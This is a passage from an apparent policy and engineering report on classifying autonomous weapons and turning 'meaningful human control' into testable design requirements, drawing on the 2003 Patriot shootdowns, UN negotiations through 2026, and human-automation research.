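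The table gives good reason to doubt that results from students carry over to control rooms, but it does not show that professionals avoid the trade-off. Only the study of air traffic controllers has a result for performance after a breakdown, so the other four rows cannot show whether extra automation made that performance worse.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, then set out to test the whole prediction. Expert operators again carried out realistic control tasks in a full nuclear simulator, and the trade-off did not appear. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, answered that features of the simulation, the measures and the results limited how much the study could prove. ("DOA" stands for degree of automation.)

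The reply has a point, although its authors were defending their own finding. A study can't show that an effect is absent unless it is able to detect it, and licensed operators are hard to recruit in large numbers. Suppose that more automation worsens performance after a breakdown by half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. If every crew works with both the higher and the lower level of automation, a study needs about 34 crews for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. With ten crews, the chance is only about 29%.

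There are also reasons to expect experts to differ from students. A nuclear operator with years of training understands the plant in detail and may use the time that automation frees to think about what the plant is doing, while a student has little to think about except the task on the screen. If this explains the results, a well-trained missile crew should resemble the nuclear operators, and a crew with the short training that Hawley criticised might be closer to the students. No experiment has tested this on missile crews, so it is only a plausible guess.

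### What levels are good for

Levels fail as a design tool because of the objections about context, simultaneous work and guidance. An engineer who has put the decision to fire at step 5 still has to choose the display, the time allowed for approval and the person who will watch the missile in flight. The worked example suggests that these choices can matter as much as the level. Experiments on levels can still suggest which arrangements to try first, and the one on weapon release is a sensible place to start, but the engineer would then have to test the arrangement with real crews.

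Levels work better for prediction, within limits. They cannot predict which of the two batteries is safer, because neither is more automated than the other. Where one design is more automated throughout, the evidence for a trade-off is fairly good for novices doing simulated tasks and unsettled for experts. Neither side has the right experiment for weapon crews. An army could run one by giving trained air-defence crews the same false tracks in semi-automatic and automatic mode and counting the friendly aircraft they shot down. If training made more difference than the mode, Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts would apply to weapons too.

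The objections are weakest when levels are used to describe a system, which was their original purpose. Most of the problems come from assigning one level to a whole system for a whole mission. An investigator could avoid many of them by recording a level for each function at each moment. For the F/A-18 shootdown in 2003, such a record would have shown that the director's order removed the last step that required a person to act, while a single level for the whole battery would have stayed the same.

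## What a classification of weapons would have to record

Even giving each function its own level of autonomy would not show whether a crew had time to think or knew that its identification friend or foe (IFF) system was failing. A classification meant to predict a weapon's performance has to include such facts, but one meant for a treaty has to be short enough for governments to agree on and clear enough for them to check.

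### Listing who does what

In 2016 two researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology advised UN negotiators not to define autonomy without first defining the team of people and machines. By then, diplomats had held three years of expert meetings on autonomous weapons and had made little progress on what autonomy is or how much human control lawful use requires. The researchers thought that the debate about autonomy concentrated too much on the machine, and the debate about meaningful human control too much on the human. Meaningful human control is the demand that people understand and influence each attack enough to judge it and answer for it.

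Two campaign groups, Article 36 and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), had each proposed a definition of meaningful human control. Article 36 wanted the operator to have "adequate contextual information", while ICRAC wanted "full contextual and situational awareness". Such phrases make it hard to tell whether the two groups would allow the same weapons. The researchers therefore listed the functions in an attack and noted whether a person or the weapon performs each one under the two definitions and the three US classes.

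Two functions are enough to show how the US classes compare:

| US class | Who selects the target | Who engages it |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | A person | The weapon |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | The weapon, unless a person stops it |
| Autonomous | The weapon | The weapon |

Both definitions of meaningful human control require a person to control the engagement, but in all three US classes the weapon controls it. The researchers concluded that if either definition became part of the law of armed conflict, all three classes would be illegal. This would outlaw the homing missiles that air forces have used for decades, which belong to the semi-autonomous class.

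This result depends heavily on what "engage" means. A pilot who picks out an enemy aircraft and fires a homing missile at it has surely taken the "positive action" that Article 36 asked for, and most people would say that the pilot engaged the target. The US directive uses the same verb for what the missile does after launch. If the campaigners and the Pentagon mean different things by it, their conflict over semi-autonomous weapons may be only a difference in wording. The comparison is still useful because it exposed a disagreement that was hard to see in the original phrases and that negotiators could settle by defining one word.

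A list of functions would not distinguish a crew that examines each track carefully from one that approves whatever the software proposes, since a person gives the approval in both cases.

### What people mix together under "autonomous"

Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, the official who later presented the 2023 directive, distinguished the command relationship between person and machine, the complexity of the machine, and the type of decision it makes. People often confuse these three things when they call a weapon autonomous.

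A landmine shows why it helps to record autonomy separately from complexity. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations points out in *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?*, an AFP report in Gulf News, that a mine is in one sense an autonomous weapon, because nobody approves the explosion when someone steps on it. But a mine is a very simple machine. An airliner's autopilot is far more complex, yet it works under a pilot's supervision and never decides whom to attack.

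The questions that the Defense Science Board offered in place of levels deal more with the people whose work the machine changes than with the machine itself. Scharre and Horowitz's dimensions, applied to Patriot, would show that switching to automatic mode changes the command relationship but not the machine's complexity. The Board's questions would also cover the tactical director at battalion headquarters, whose order to ready the launchers meant something different after the switch.

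The Board wrote for designers, who do not yet know which crew will operate the weapon or what will be broken when it is used. Scharre and Horowitz wanted to clear up an argument about definitions. As a result, neither scheme records whether a particular crew can judge the machine's labels, or where the machine is known to fail.

### One Patriot battery, classified twice

The battery that shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado on 23 March 2003 is easy to classify as human-in-the-loop, because its crew decided to fire.

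The table lists six kinds of fact about the same battery, taken from the official findings, along with how an inspector might have checked each one.

| Kind of fact | The battery on 23 March 2003 | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | The software classified the track; the crew queried it by IFF and decided to fire | Watch a demonstration |
| Time available | About one minute | Time the crew in realistic exercises |
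| Mode and settings | The crew made the decision to fire; codes for the unencrypted IFF mode were not loaded | Read the settings on the day |
| Crew competence | Trained to react quickly to generic threats, with little attention to false alarms | Test the crew with false tracks it does not expect |
| Known limits | Very broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which a descending aircraft without an IFF reply could meet | Read the criteria and test them against friendly flight paths |
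| Links to other units | Radio relay through a neighbouring battery; no proper voice and data links of its own | Try the links on the day |

Together, these facts left the crew a minute to catch a mistake that it had neither the information nor the training to recognise, though each might have been tolerable alone.

The second classification also shows what someone could have improved. Tighter criteria, the missing codes or proper communications equipment would each have changed a row of the table, but the battery would still have been classified as "in the loop".

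These facts come partly from hindsight, because investigators found them while looking for the causes of a known accident. An officer who filled in the same form the day before the accident might have listed a dozen other weaknesses, or might not have realised that the missile criteria were too broad. The fault in the Tornado's IFF would not have appeared on the form at all, because it was in the aircraft and not in the battery.

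An army could test whether such a record is useful by compiling one for each of its batteries before a large exercise, then checking whether the records predict which crews fire at friendly aircraft. The loop label could not predict any difference between crews that all approve their own shots, because it is the same for each of them.

### What the record would cost

Some of these facts change much more often than others. Functions and known limits change mainly when engineers alter the equipment or its software. A crew's competence changes when its members move to new posts, and settings and links can change within an hour. A ministry register could hold the slow-changing facts, but only the unit could keep the rest up to date.

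Crew competence probably takes the longest to measure. Suppose an army wants to be 95% sure that a crew wrongly accepts fewer than 1% of false tracks. If the true rate were 1%, the chance that the crew would correctly reject *n* false tracks in a row would be 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% only when *n* reaches 299, so the crew would have to reject 299 false tracks without a mistake, which would take about 50 hours at ten minutes each.

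If every track were false, the crew would soon notice, so the testers would have to mix in genuine ones. With nine genuine tracks for each false one, the test would take 2,990 tracks and about 500 hours, or more than 12 working weeks for one crew. Testers could shorten this by running several tracks at once or by accepting a weaker result. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 false tracks, or roughly 100 hours with the genuine ones mixed in. A new crew member or a major software update would put either result in doubt.

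A weapon's limits are also hard to establish, because they depend on where and when it is used. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, reported in 2017 that the performance of automatic targeting declined rapidly in cluttered surroundings and bad weather. Targeting technology has improved since, but a test in a clear desert sky is still a poor guide to performance over a crowded airport in the rain.

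Secrecy is another problem, because a list of the situations in which a battery misidentifies its targets would help an enemy. Armed forces can keep such a list for their own use, and have good reason to, but they are unlikely to give it to foreign inspectors. At the UN talks in September 2026, Turkey stated for the record that nothing in the agreed text should require states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data, according to an automatic UN transcript.

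### The case for a simple line

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof objected that Scharre and Horowitz's three dimensions add "a confusing and unnecessary level of particularity" to a definition. She accepted that such distinctions could be extremely useful in research and development, but argued that a treaty does not need them because its purpose is to regulate weapons that might use lethal force independently.

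Her argument is even stronger against a record with six kinds of fact. If a weapon's legal class depended on its crew, the same battery could become unlawful when two experienced operators left, and a government could not tell from a purchase contract whether it was buying a prohibited weapon. Even if each kind of fact had only three possible values, there would be 3⁶ = 729 possible records. Diplomats have argued for more than ten years about one definition, and they are not going to negotiate rules for all of these records.

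The US classes avoid this problem. They depend mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets rather than on the weapon's sophistication (Congressional Research Service, 2026). An official who knows what the operator has to do can classify the weapon without testing anyone.

But a short definition can still be unclear. The directive uses the phrase "select and engage", while US Senate bill S. 4697 uses "identify, select, or engage". Read literally and without the rest of the bill, the "or" would make the second phrase cover a homing missile whose target a pilot had chosen, because the missile engages the target by itself.

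A single class can also contain weapons that few people would want to treat alike. E-International Relations' *‘Effective, Deployable, Accountable* (2021) observes that defensive systems such as Phalanx, Patriot and Iron Dome have been able to identify, select and engage targets without further human involvement for decades, with relatively little controversy. It attributes this to the strict limits within which they operate and to the fact that they mostly attack incoming missiles and shells. Those are facts about the targets and the situation, which a loop label leaves out. (The friendly aircraft that Patriot destroyed in 2003 suggest that "strict limits" is a little generous.)

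Loop labels are also hard to check. Two drones may look identical even if only one waits for approval, and a software update could remove that step. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information does not always show how far people were involved in a particular attack. An inspector would need logs or access to the software to verify the label, much as they would to verify the longer record.

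An army could give a weapon a fixed class and separately set conditions for its use that depend on the crew, the settings and the links. Aviation authorities already handle changing facts this way. They certify an airliner and license its pilots separately, so when a pilot fails a check and stops flying, the aircraft stays certified. The Israeli Patriot crews worked under a similar rule, and came off alert duty when they failed an examination.

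### The line in the UN text

Negotiators at the United Nations reached a similar combination. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1980, restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, and its members decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026, a group of governmental experts worked on "elements of an instrument" for lethal autonomous weapons systems. Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired the group, which adopted its report in Geneva in September 2026.

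The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a negotiating draft from 18 December, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator" in those tasks. This definition still depends on whether a human is in the loop, but it applies that test to three listed functions. A weapon meets it even if an operator set the target parameters beforehand.

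Shortly before the group adopted the final wording, in den Bosch explained how to read it. According to the United Nations transcript, he said a system should be judged by what it can do, regardless of its designed purpose or primary function. He also distinguished a particular group of targets that the attackers have chosen, such as one formation, from a general category within which the weapon chooses. The wording covers a weapon that finds its own targets within a category.

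On this reading, a Patriot battery in semi-automatic mode would presumably be covered, because it can engage by itself once someone turns the switch. Its class under the US directive changes with the switch, but its class here does not. That makes the distinction much easier to apply, although it puts the battery in the same class whether its crew is careful or careless, and whether it spends the night in manual or automatic mode. The December draft also let states exclude certain types of system later, so whether Patriot would be covered isn't settled.

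Systems that only recommend targets are mostly outside the line, since a person still approves each attack. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy told AFP that the agenda was "very narrow" for this reason. He said that US forces had engaged as many as 1,000 targets a day in Iran in 2026, or one every 86 seconds around the clock. That rate does not show how long anyone considered each target, because many teams may have worked in parallel. A record of the time available would show this, whereas "in the loop" could describe a decision made in an hour or in a few seconds. De Roucy-Rochegonde asked in the same Gulf News report what supervision would keep operators from rubber-stamping the machine's recommendations.

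### The conditions on use

The rest of the December draft is closer to the longer record. States should ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and the draft lists measures for doing so. Set against the six kinds of fact, its coverage is uneven:

| Kind of fact | Measures in the December 2025 draft |
|---|---|
| Functions | A human assesses legal obligations, including the effects of identification, selection and engagement |
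| Time available | Limits on how long the weapon operates, and a way to deactivate it in time; no minimum time for a person to decide |
| Mode and settings | Understandable interfaces; the system may not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention |
| Crew competence | Training in what the weapon can and cannot do; measures against automation bias |
| Known limits | Testing, including realistic simulations; effects that those responsible can anticipate and control |
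| Links to other units | A responsible chain of command; nothing specific on coordination between neighbouring units |

The last row would have left out much of what went wrong on the USS Gettysburg, because a ship can be under a responsible chain of command and still not receive the plan of the air wing operating alongside it.

Some of these conditions became weaker in the final week. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final text dropped earlier drafts' references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, design and development, and blames states including Russia and the United States. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but Austria also complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

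The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had asked states to keep that language. Its August *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called testing in realistic and variable conditions, along with adequately predictable and reliable targeting functions, essential to meaningful human control. Without such requirements, a state has less of a duty to find out where its weapon fails, which was the row of the Patriot record that mattered most in the Tornado case.

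One delegation gave a good reason for hesitating over the words, according to another United Nations transcript. It said that "predictable" and "explainable" have separate technical meanings, which made it hard to find agreed terms. It suggested that a system should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement. This is sensible, but how much is enough depends on the person judging and the time available, so applying the suggestion requires facts about the crew.

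In den Bosch also changed an earlier version that would have had states ensure that people understand the weapon. The new version requires only that people *can* understand it. He explained that understanding "is difficult to ensure", according to the transcript of a session that week, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). A manual and a clear display might satisfy the new wording, while the old wording would have required some evidence about the actual crew. Governments might not want to promise such evidence, given the 500 hours of testing in the example above.

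### The November Review Conference

The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the group's work. When it ended early on Saturday 21 November, it had given the experts a new mandate for 2027 and 2028 but had not decided to negotiate a treaty. Anews reports that the group will develop an instrument on how international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. In 2028 the group is to recommend whether the instrument should be binding.

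Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters. Under the consensus rule, a single objection can block an agreement. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC called it a missed opportunity and urged states to act on a General Assembly committee's resolution from October, in which 163 states called for negotiations.

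The experts now have two years in which they could restore the testing language or add what the December draft lacked, such as a minimum time for decisions or coordination between units. Their governments disagree about whether an international text should go into such detail. Russia told a preparatory meeting in September that states should choose the specific forms and methods of human control for themselves, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript. Turkey said that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control of a weapon. If these views prevail, countries may share a description of autonomous weapons while each decides for itself what its crews must know, how long they must have to make decisions and who checks that these requirements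 are met.

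## Turning meaningful human control into design requirements

The phrase "meaningful human control" doesn't specify anything that contract writers, engineers or testers can measure. If each government decides for itself what its crews must know and how much time they must have, its defence ministry has to write those decisions into a contract that engineers can build a weapon to and testers can check it against.

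The phrase rests on two premises, which Roff and Moyes set out in *Meaningful Human Control*, written for the campaign group Article 36 in 2016. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates that they should, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not in control in any substantive sense. The second premise rules out some attacks that would count as human-in-the-loop, but an engineer still has to work out how much awareness is enough.

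### Two definitions that nobody can build to

Suppose two companies bid to build a console for a missile battery, and the contract uses Article 36's phrase "adequate contextual information". One company's console puts a label on each contact. The other's also shows the data behind the label, the state of the IFF equipment and when friendly aircraft are due to return. Both companies can claim their information is adequate, because the contract doesn't specify what the crew must be able to decide with it.

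ICRAC's phrase, "full contextual and situational awareness", has the opposite fault of setting a standard no console could meet, because no crew knows everything about the area around a target. A company that tried to comply might add every data feed it could find, and a crew with one minute to decide would spend most of it reading. Awareness also depends on the person using the console, so the company can't guarantee it through design alone.

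Marc Canellas and Rachel Haga, the Georgia Tech researchers who compared both definitions with the US weapon classes, warned in Technology and Society that such wording leaves the design decisions to each government or manufacturer. Two designers would probably interpret it differently, and one acting in bad faith could comply with the wording while ignoring its purpose. The result might be a weapon that only appears to be under human control, whose operator is held responsible for actions that nobody could expect them to control.

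The campaigners were writing for diplomats, and Roff and Moyes explain that they left the details open to encourage discussion and agreement. That is a reasonable way to start a negotiation, and both groups later became more specific. Article 36 (2016) proposed four elements: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user; timely human judgement with a chance to intervene; and accountability. Sharkey, writing as ICRAC's chair, listed five conditions in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*. The operator should be aware of the target area, able to react to changes since the attack was planned, mentally engaged in the attack, given enough time to deliberate, and able to stop the attack quickly.

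A legal study, *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022), reviewed official statements and papers from 2013 to 2021 and also found five core elements: awareness, weaponeering (matching a weapon to a target), control of the context, prediction and accountability. The lists overlap considerably, but a tester would still need to know what to measure and what result counts as a pass.

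### Five requirements that a crew can pass or fail

The table turns the demand into five requirements. The pass conditions are illustrative, and a government would have to choose its own.

| Requirement | Measure | Illustrative pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Stop an exercise without warning, blank the screens and ask the crew about nearby friendly aircraft, faulty equipment and the data behind a label | 90% of answers are correct, and every crew knows when its IFF is unreliable |
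| Time | Time each engagement from detection to the last moment at which an abort would work | The crew finishes its checks and decides in time in 95% of trials, including trials with slow communications |
| Authority | Compare the people who would answer for each function with those who can refuse, change or stop it | Nobody answers for a function that he or she cannot influence |
| Competence | Mix false tracks with genuine ones in an exercise | The crew accepts fewer than 5% of the false tracks and rejects fewer than 5% of the genuine ones |
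| Means to stop | Send abort commands with the main communications link working and with it cut | 99% take effect within two seconds while a link works, and a weapon that loses contact stops attacking |

The information test uses a method that Mica Endsley developed to measure pilots' awareness. It tests the crew and the console together, so a company couldn't pass by adding screens that nobody has time to read. Some pilots in Sarter and Woods's cockpit study failed to use what they knew. The information test can't detect this failure, so the competence test presents false tracks and counts decisions.

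The competence requirement has two halves because a crew could avoid accepting any false tracks by refusing every engagement. The last requirement follows the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), which calls for users to be able to intervene and deactivate a weapon in time, and for the weapon to destroy or neutralise itself where necessary.

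A crew could do well on each requirement and still often lack control. Suppose it has enough information in 95% of engagements, enough time in 95%, and so on for all five. If the failures are independent, the share of engagements in which it has everything it needs is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77.

If each of the five requirements holds in 95% of engagements, the share in which all five hold can range from 75%, when the failures never coincide, to 95%, when they always do. Testers therefore have to count the engagements in which all five hold at once. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes meaningful human control as a property that emerges from interaction within the team, and several people may exercise it at different moments, so on that view no component could pass the test alone.

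### A time budget for one engagement

Suppose a battery in automatic mode detects a contact, launches a missile 22 seconds later unless somebody stops it, and can abort the missile until 40 seconds after detection. The half second for the operator's reaction comes from *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), by the robotics professor Mary Cummings, in Technology and Society. Every other duration in this example is invented.

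| Step | Seconds it takes | Seconds left |
|---|---|---|
| Start: detection | – | 40 |
| Radar and software form a track and classify it | 6 | 34 |
| Console displays the label | 2 | 32 |
| Operator notices it | 3 | 29 |
| Operator queries the contact by IFF and reads the result | 5 | 24 |
| Operator asks headquarters about friendly aircraft and gets an answer | 12 | 12 |
| Operator reacts and presses the abort button | 0.5 | 11.5 |
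| Command reaches the missile | 1.5 | 10 |

The operator has ten seconds to think, a quarter of the time a brochure might advertise, and only four if he is to prevent the launch. By the time he has read the IFF result, 16 of the first 22 seconds have gone, and stopping the launch takes another two, so he has no time to call headquarters.

If the call takes 25 seconds instead of 12, the abort will come three seconds too late even if the operator decides instantly. Whether the same battery and crew passed the time test would therefore depend on whether the line was busy.

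Averages can mislead here too. Suppose that operators need eight seconds on average to judge what they have learned. The whole process then takes 38 seconds, apparently within the limit. But if the total varies from one engagement to the next with a standard deviation of five seconds, and follows a normal distribution, the operator will be late about 34% of the time. To be on time in 95% of engagements, the average has to fall to

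40 − 1.645 × 5 ≈ 31.8 seconds.

Showing the aircraft's return times on the console might replace the 12-second call with three seconds of reading. The average would drop to 29 seconds, and if the variation stayed the same, the operator would be late in about 1.4% of engagements. In this case, listing the return times would improve human control more than making the abort button work a second faster.

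Extra time doesn't help a crew that can't get the information it needs, as the Tornado shootdown showed.

Some weapons fire too quickly for a person to approve or veto each shot, however the console is designed. Canellas and Haga describe a German system for protecting vehicles that fires at incoming missiles within 400 milliseconds, while a fully attentive person needs half a second to see a problem and act. People can control this system only by deciding where and when to switch it on.

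### When the decision comes before the target

A commander who sends out a weapon that searches for its own targets also has to judge in advance whether its strikes would be lawful. According to the ICRC, the commander doesn't know exactly what the weapon will strike, or when or where, so this judgment has to cover every possible strike, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under strict limits.

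Article 36 (2015) had explained what those limits should cover. A user has less control if the weapon operates for longer or over a wider area, if it recognises targets by broader signs, or if more people and objects in the area match those signs.

The first two multiply each other. Suppose that a weapon attacks vehicles matching a certain profile, and that a civilian vehicle matching it enters each square kilometre once every 50 hours on average. If vehicles arrive independently and the weapon searches 10 square kilometres for half an hour, the expected number is

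10 × 0.5 ÷ 50 = 0.1,

which gives roughly a 10% chance that at least one appears. If it searches 100 square kilometres for three hours, the expected number is six and the chance is over 99%. A requirement for such a weapon could therefore set a maximum expected number of wrong matches, and a commander who wanted to search a wider area would have to shorten the mission or find a quieter place. Somebody would need reliable figures for civilian traffic, which are hard to get in a war.

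### Dividing the functions

Engineers who specialise in function allocation have methods for deciding who should do what in the first place. Karen Feigh and Amy Pritchett, also of Georgia Tech, set five requirements for a good division of work, which Canellas and Haga proposed applying to weapons:

1. Each person or machine can perform every function it receives.
2. Each can perform all its functions together.
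3. The division requires only a reasonable amount of teamwork.
4. It suits the way the work changes over time.
5. It results from deliberate design decisions.

A design would fail the second requirement if it gave an operator three simple tasks and time for only two. Patriot's developers would have had trouble meeting the fifth, since they included an automatic mode partly because an earlier missile system had one.

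Canellas and Haga stress that these requirements concern performance and don't prescribe a role for a human. If the goal is an attack that complies with the laws of war, a weapon that reliably complied by itself would meet them. Someone who thinks letting a machine decide to kill violates human dignity would still reject that weapon. A government that shares this view would have to assign that decision to a person first, then use the method to divide the remaining tasks.

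Pritchett, Feigh and colleagues also proposed eight metrics for comparing divisions of work:

| Metric | Example of what to check in a missile battery |
|---|---|
| Workload | How many tasks each crew member has at once |
| Stability of the work environment | Whether the crew can foresee what it will have to do next |
| Mismatches between responsibility and authority | Who would answer for a launch that the software decided on |
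| Incoherent allocation | Whether one job is split so that people keep passing pieces of it back and forth |
| Interruptive automation | How often an alert breaks into another check |
| Automation's boundary conditions | How often the software meets situations it cannot handle |
| Limits on human adaptation | Whether the crew can change its way of working during a surge |
| Mission performance | How many hostile missiles get through and how many friendly aircraft the battery hits |

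Improving a design on one metric can make it worse on another. For example, requiring the crew to approve each launch gives them more authority over an outcome they are responsible for, but also adds to their workload. A buyer can see this trade-off in the metrics but still has to decide how much extra work is acceptable.

A mismatch arises when someone is responsible for an outcome but somebody or something else has the authority to bring it about. In airliners, the crew remains responsible for safety while the autopilot controls much of the flight. Pritchett and colleagues modelled several ways of dividing cockpit work, counted the mismatches in each, and ran simulations to find which gave the crew the least work.

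Mismatches can be counted the same way for Patriot. In automatic mode, the software classifies the track, selects the target and launches, while the crew can abort the missile in flight. If the crew is responsible for all four functions, the three that the software performs are mismatches. Semi-automatic mode returns the launch decision to the crew, which leaves two mismatches. An army can also remove a mismatch by moving the responsibility, for example by making the commander who orders automatic mode responsible for what the software launches.

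This count doesn't measure whether people can use the authority they have on paper. For example, an operator who has the formal power to prevent a launch, but only four seconds to do it, would not be counted as a mismatch. The count therefore needs to be used together with the time test.

In 2016, Canellas and Haga knew of no simulations of people working with autonomous weapons, so they were recommending methods proven mainly in cockpits. Missile crews also face an enemy who tries to deceive them, a problem airline pilots don't normally have.

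### Finding out who needs what from whom

Matthew Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues developed coactive design for teams of people and robots. It focuses on how the partners depend on each other, whereas function allocation starts from who performs each task. Its main tool is interdependence analysis. For each task, the designer rates each partner as "can do it alone", "can do it alone but not fully reliably", "needs help" or "cannot do it". The designer then rates whether the other partner could add efficiency, reliability, help without which the task fails, or nothing. Each useful dependence becomes a requirement for what the partners must be able to see, foresee or redirect.

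Here is a small analysis of one engagement, with invented ratings:

| Task | Machine performs it | Crew's support | Crew performs it | Machine's support | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the contact | Can do it alone | None | Cannot do it | – | Show when radar coverage is reduced |
| Identify it | Not fully reliable | Adds reliability | Needs help | Essential | Show the data behind the label and any IFF fault |
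| Check for returning aircraft | Needs help | Essential | Not fully reliable | Adds reliability | Put the return schedule on the console and let the crew correct it |
| Abort the missile | Needs help | Essential | Needs help | Essential | Show the seconds left and confirm that the command arrived |

The second row shows that even if the machine does the identification, the crew could make it more reliable, but only if the crew can see what information the machine used. The third row shows that the crew and the machine both depend on information from outside the battery, so even a perfect console would need a connection to the air wing. A designer who only allocated functions might assign identification to the machine and miss both requirements.

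The ratings depend on the designer's judgement, and an optimistic designer will find few dependencies. The ratings also describe equipment that is working normally. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) of Synoptix, a British consultancy, offer a way to look for breakdowns at the same stage. They draw the decisions of person and machine as two linked cycles, mark each point where information passes between them, and ask how that exchange could fail.

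Their example is an invented airport where software recommends an order for landings. If a recommendation keeps changing or takes too long to understand, the controller might start ignoring the software or following it without understanding it. They trace this problem back to two possible causes: unusual data near the edge of what the software can handle, and software that reacts strongly to small changes. Applied to a missile battery, the method might lead an engineer to ask what an operator does when a label flips between "aircraft" and "missile" during a ten-second decision. The method has not yet been shown to find faults in a real system that other methods would miss.

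Designers also need to learn from the people who do the work. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, published its *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* in 2018 to help designers turn what they learn into requirements. According to the summary on CPS-VO, a research website, Patricia McDermott and colleagues based the guide on a literature search in 2016 and 2017. Its ten themes include observability, predictability, directability, common ground, directing attention and calibrated trust, which means trusting a system as much as it deserves.

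The guide contains a set of general requirements, an interview method and instructions for collecting data. A designer might ask Patriot operators which labels they have learned to distrust, then turn the general requirement for observability into a specific requirement to show which missile criteria a track has met. The interviews could also uncover workarounds that hide a system's limits from headquarters. However, operators can't report surprises they haven't had yet, so designers would still need to test the system with false tracks.

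### Fourteen rules for a prototype

Once there is a prototype, evaluators can compare it with a checklist. The 14 design rules that Jalaeian and colleagues published in December 2025 are meant for this stage. They support five kinds of mental work: noticing events, making sense of them, adapting to them, looking at them from different perspectives, and coordinating with the machine.

Two groups of practitioners tried the rules. Eight people in the first group evaluated five designs. The 13 in the second group were trained in the method, and each rated two technologies. They scored every rule from 1 (clearly violated) to 5 (clearly applied) and gave a written reason. Jalaeian and colleagues call for empirical tests of how well the rules work in practice.

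One rule requires a display to reveal when the machine's picture differs from the real world, even if the machine registers no error. Patriot crews lacked such a display in 2003. It is hard to build because software can't flag a mistake it hasn't detected. The designer has to show independent evidence, such as the raw track and the state of the IFF, beside the machine's conclusion so the crew can spot the difference.

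Another rule is to use the least assertive form of help that will do the job. The forms range from displaying data, through highlighting, recommending and interrupting, to taking over control. The nurse experiment, which Morey and Rayo also worked on, gives this rule some support, because misleading predictions did more harm than misleading highlights. But operators may take longer to notice a less assertive signal. If noticing took eight seconds instead of the three in the earlier time budget, the operator would lose half their thinking time.

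Another rule requires that people have the time and ability to take a larger part in the work when necessary. A crew that can keep up only by accepting every label would fail this requirement, even with an excellent display.

A ministry could require evaluators to rate an early prototype and reject any design that clearly violated one of the rules. Finding a fault this way would be much cheaper than finding it in a full exercise, but a high score would not guarantee that a crew could pass the five tests.

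### Certifying the weapon instead

Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot, thinks that requiring human control at the moment of attack puts people where they are least reliable. In 1994, the pilots of two American F-15s enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. A controller on a radar aircraft had allowed the helicopters into the zone, but the controller on the same aircraft who was talking to the fighter pilots didn't know. One investigation counted 130 human errors that contributed to the shootdown.

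She proposes "meaningful human certification" in two layers. Senior officials would certify that a target is legitimate under specified conditions, and testers would certify that the weapon identifies and engages such targets better than people would in similar circumstances. She argued in 2019 that the Tomahawk cruise missile already met this standard for fixed, well-mapped targets. For moving targets, she wanted to keep human control for the time being because unfamiliar views, such as a school bus on its side, confused computer vision too easily.

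Her other case shows the limits of the first layer. In May 1999, a US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. The intended target was a supply warehouse about 500 yards away, but the maps were faulty and a review missed the error. Certifying the weapon would not have prevented the strike, because it hit the location people had selected.

Comparing the weapon with people also takes a lot of testing. If people misidentify 5% of targets and the weapon misidentifies 2%, testers need to try each on about 590 targets to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The result applies only to conditions like those in the test. Cummings acknowledges that engineers don't yet know how to predict such systems' errors in unforeseen conditions.

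Her proposal would change how some of the five requirements apply, but would not remove them. For a fixed target, the information and competence tests would apply to the officials who approve it, and the time budget would cover days of planning instead of seconds at a console. A weapon that identifies targets itself would also have to pass the better-than-human test. Testers should compare the weapon alone with a crew using it.

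Sharkey draws nearly the opposite lesson from Cummings's own research. In an experiment on supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight, operators were significantly less accurate when the computer recommended a single solution and it was wrong. Sharkey concludes that it is unacceptable for a program to select a target and merely ask a person to approve it, and that a person should either choose the target or have enough time to deliberate over several suggestions. That would add a rule that the crew must form its own view before the console shows a recommendation.

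Certification and control could also support each other. Article 36's *Evaluating human control* (2017) suggests that states carry out an international commitment to human control through their national weapon reviews, in which they examine whether a new weapon is lawful. Reviewers could refuse to approve a weapon until it had passed certification with a trained crew.

### Whether practice has already lowered the standard

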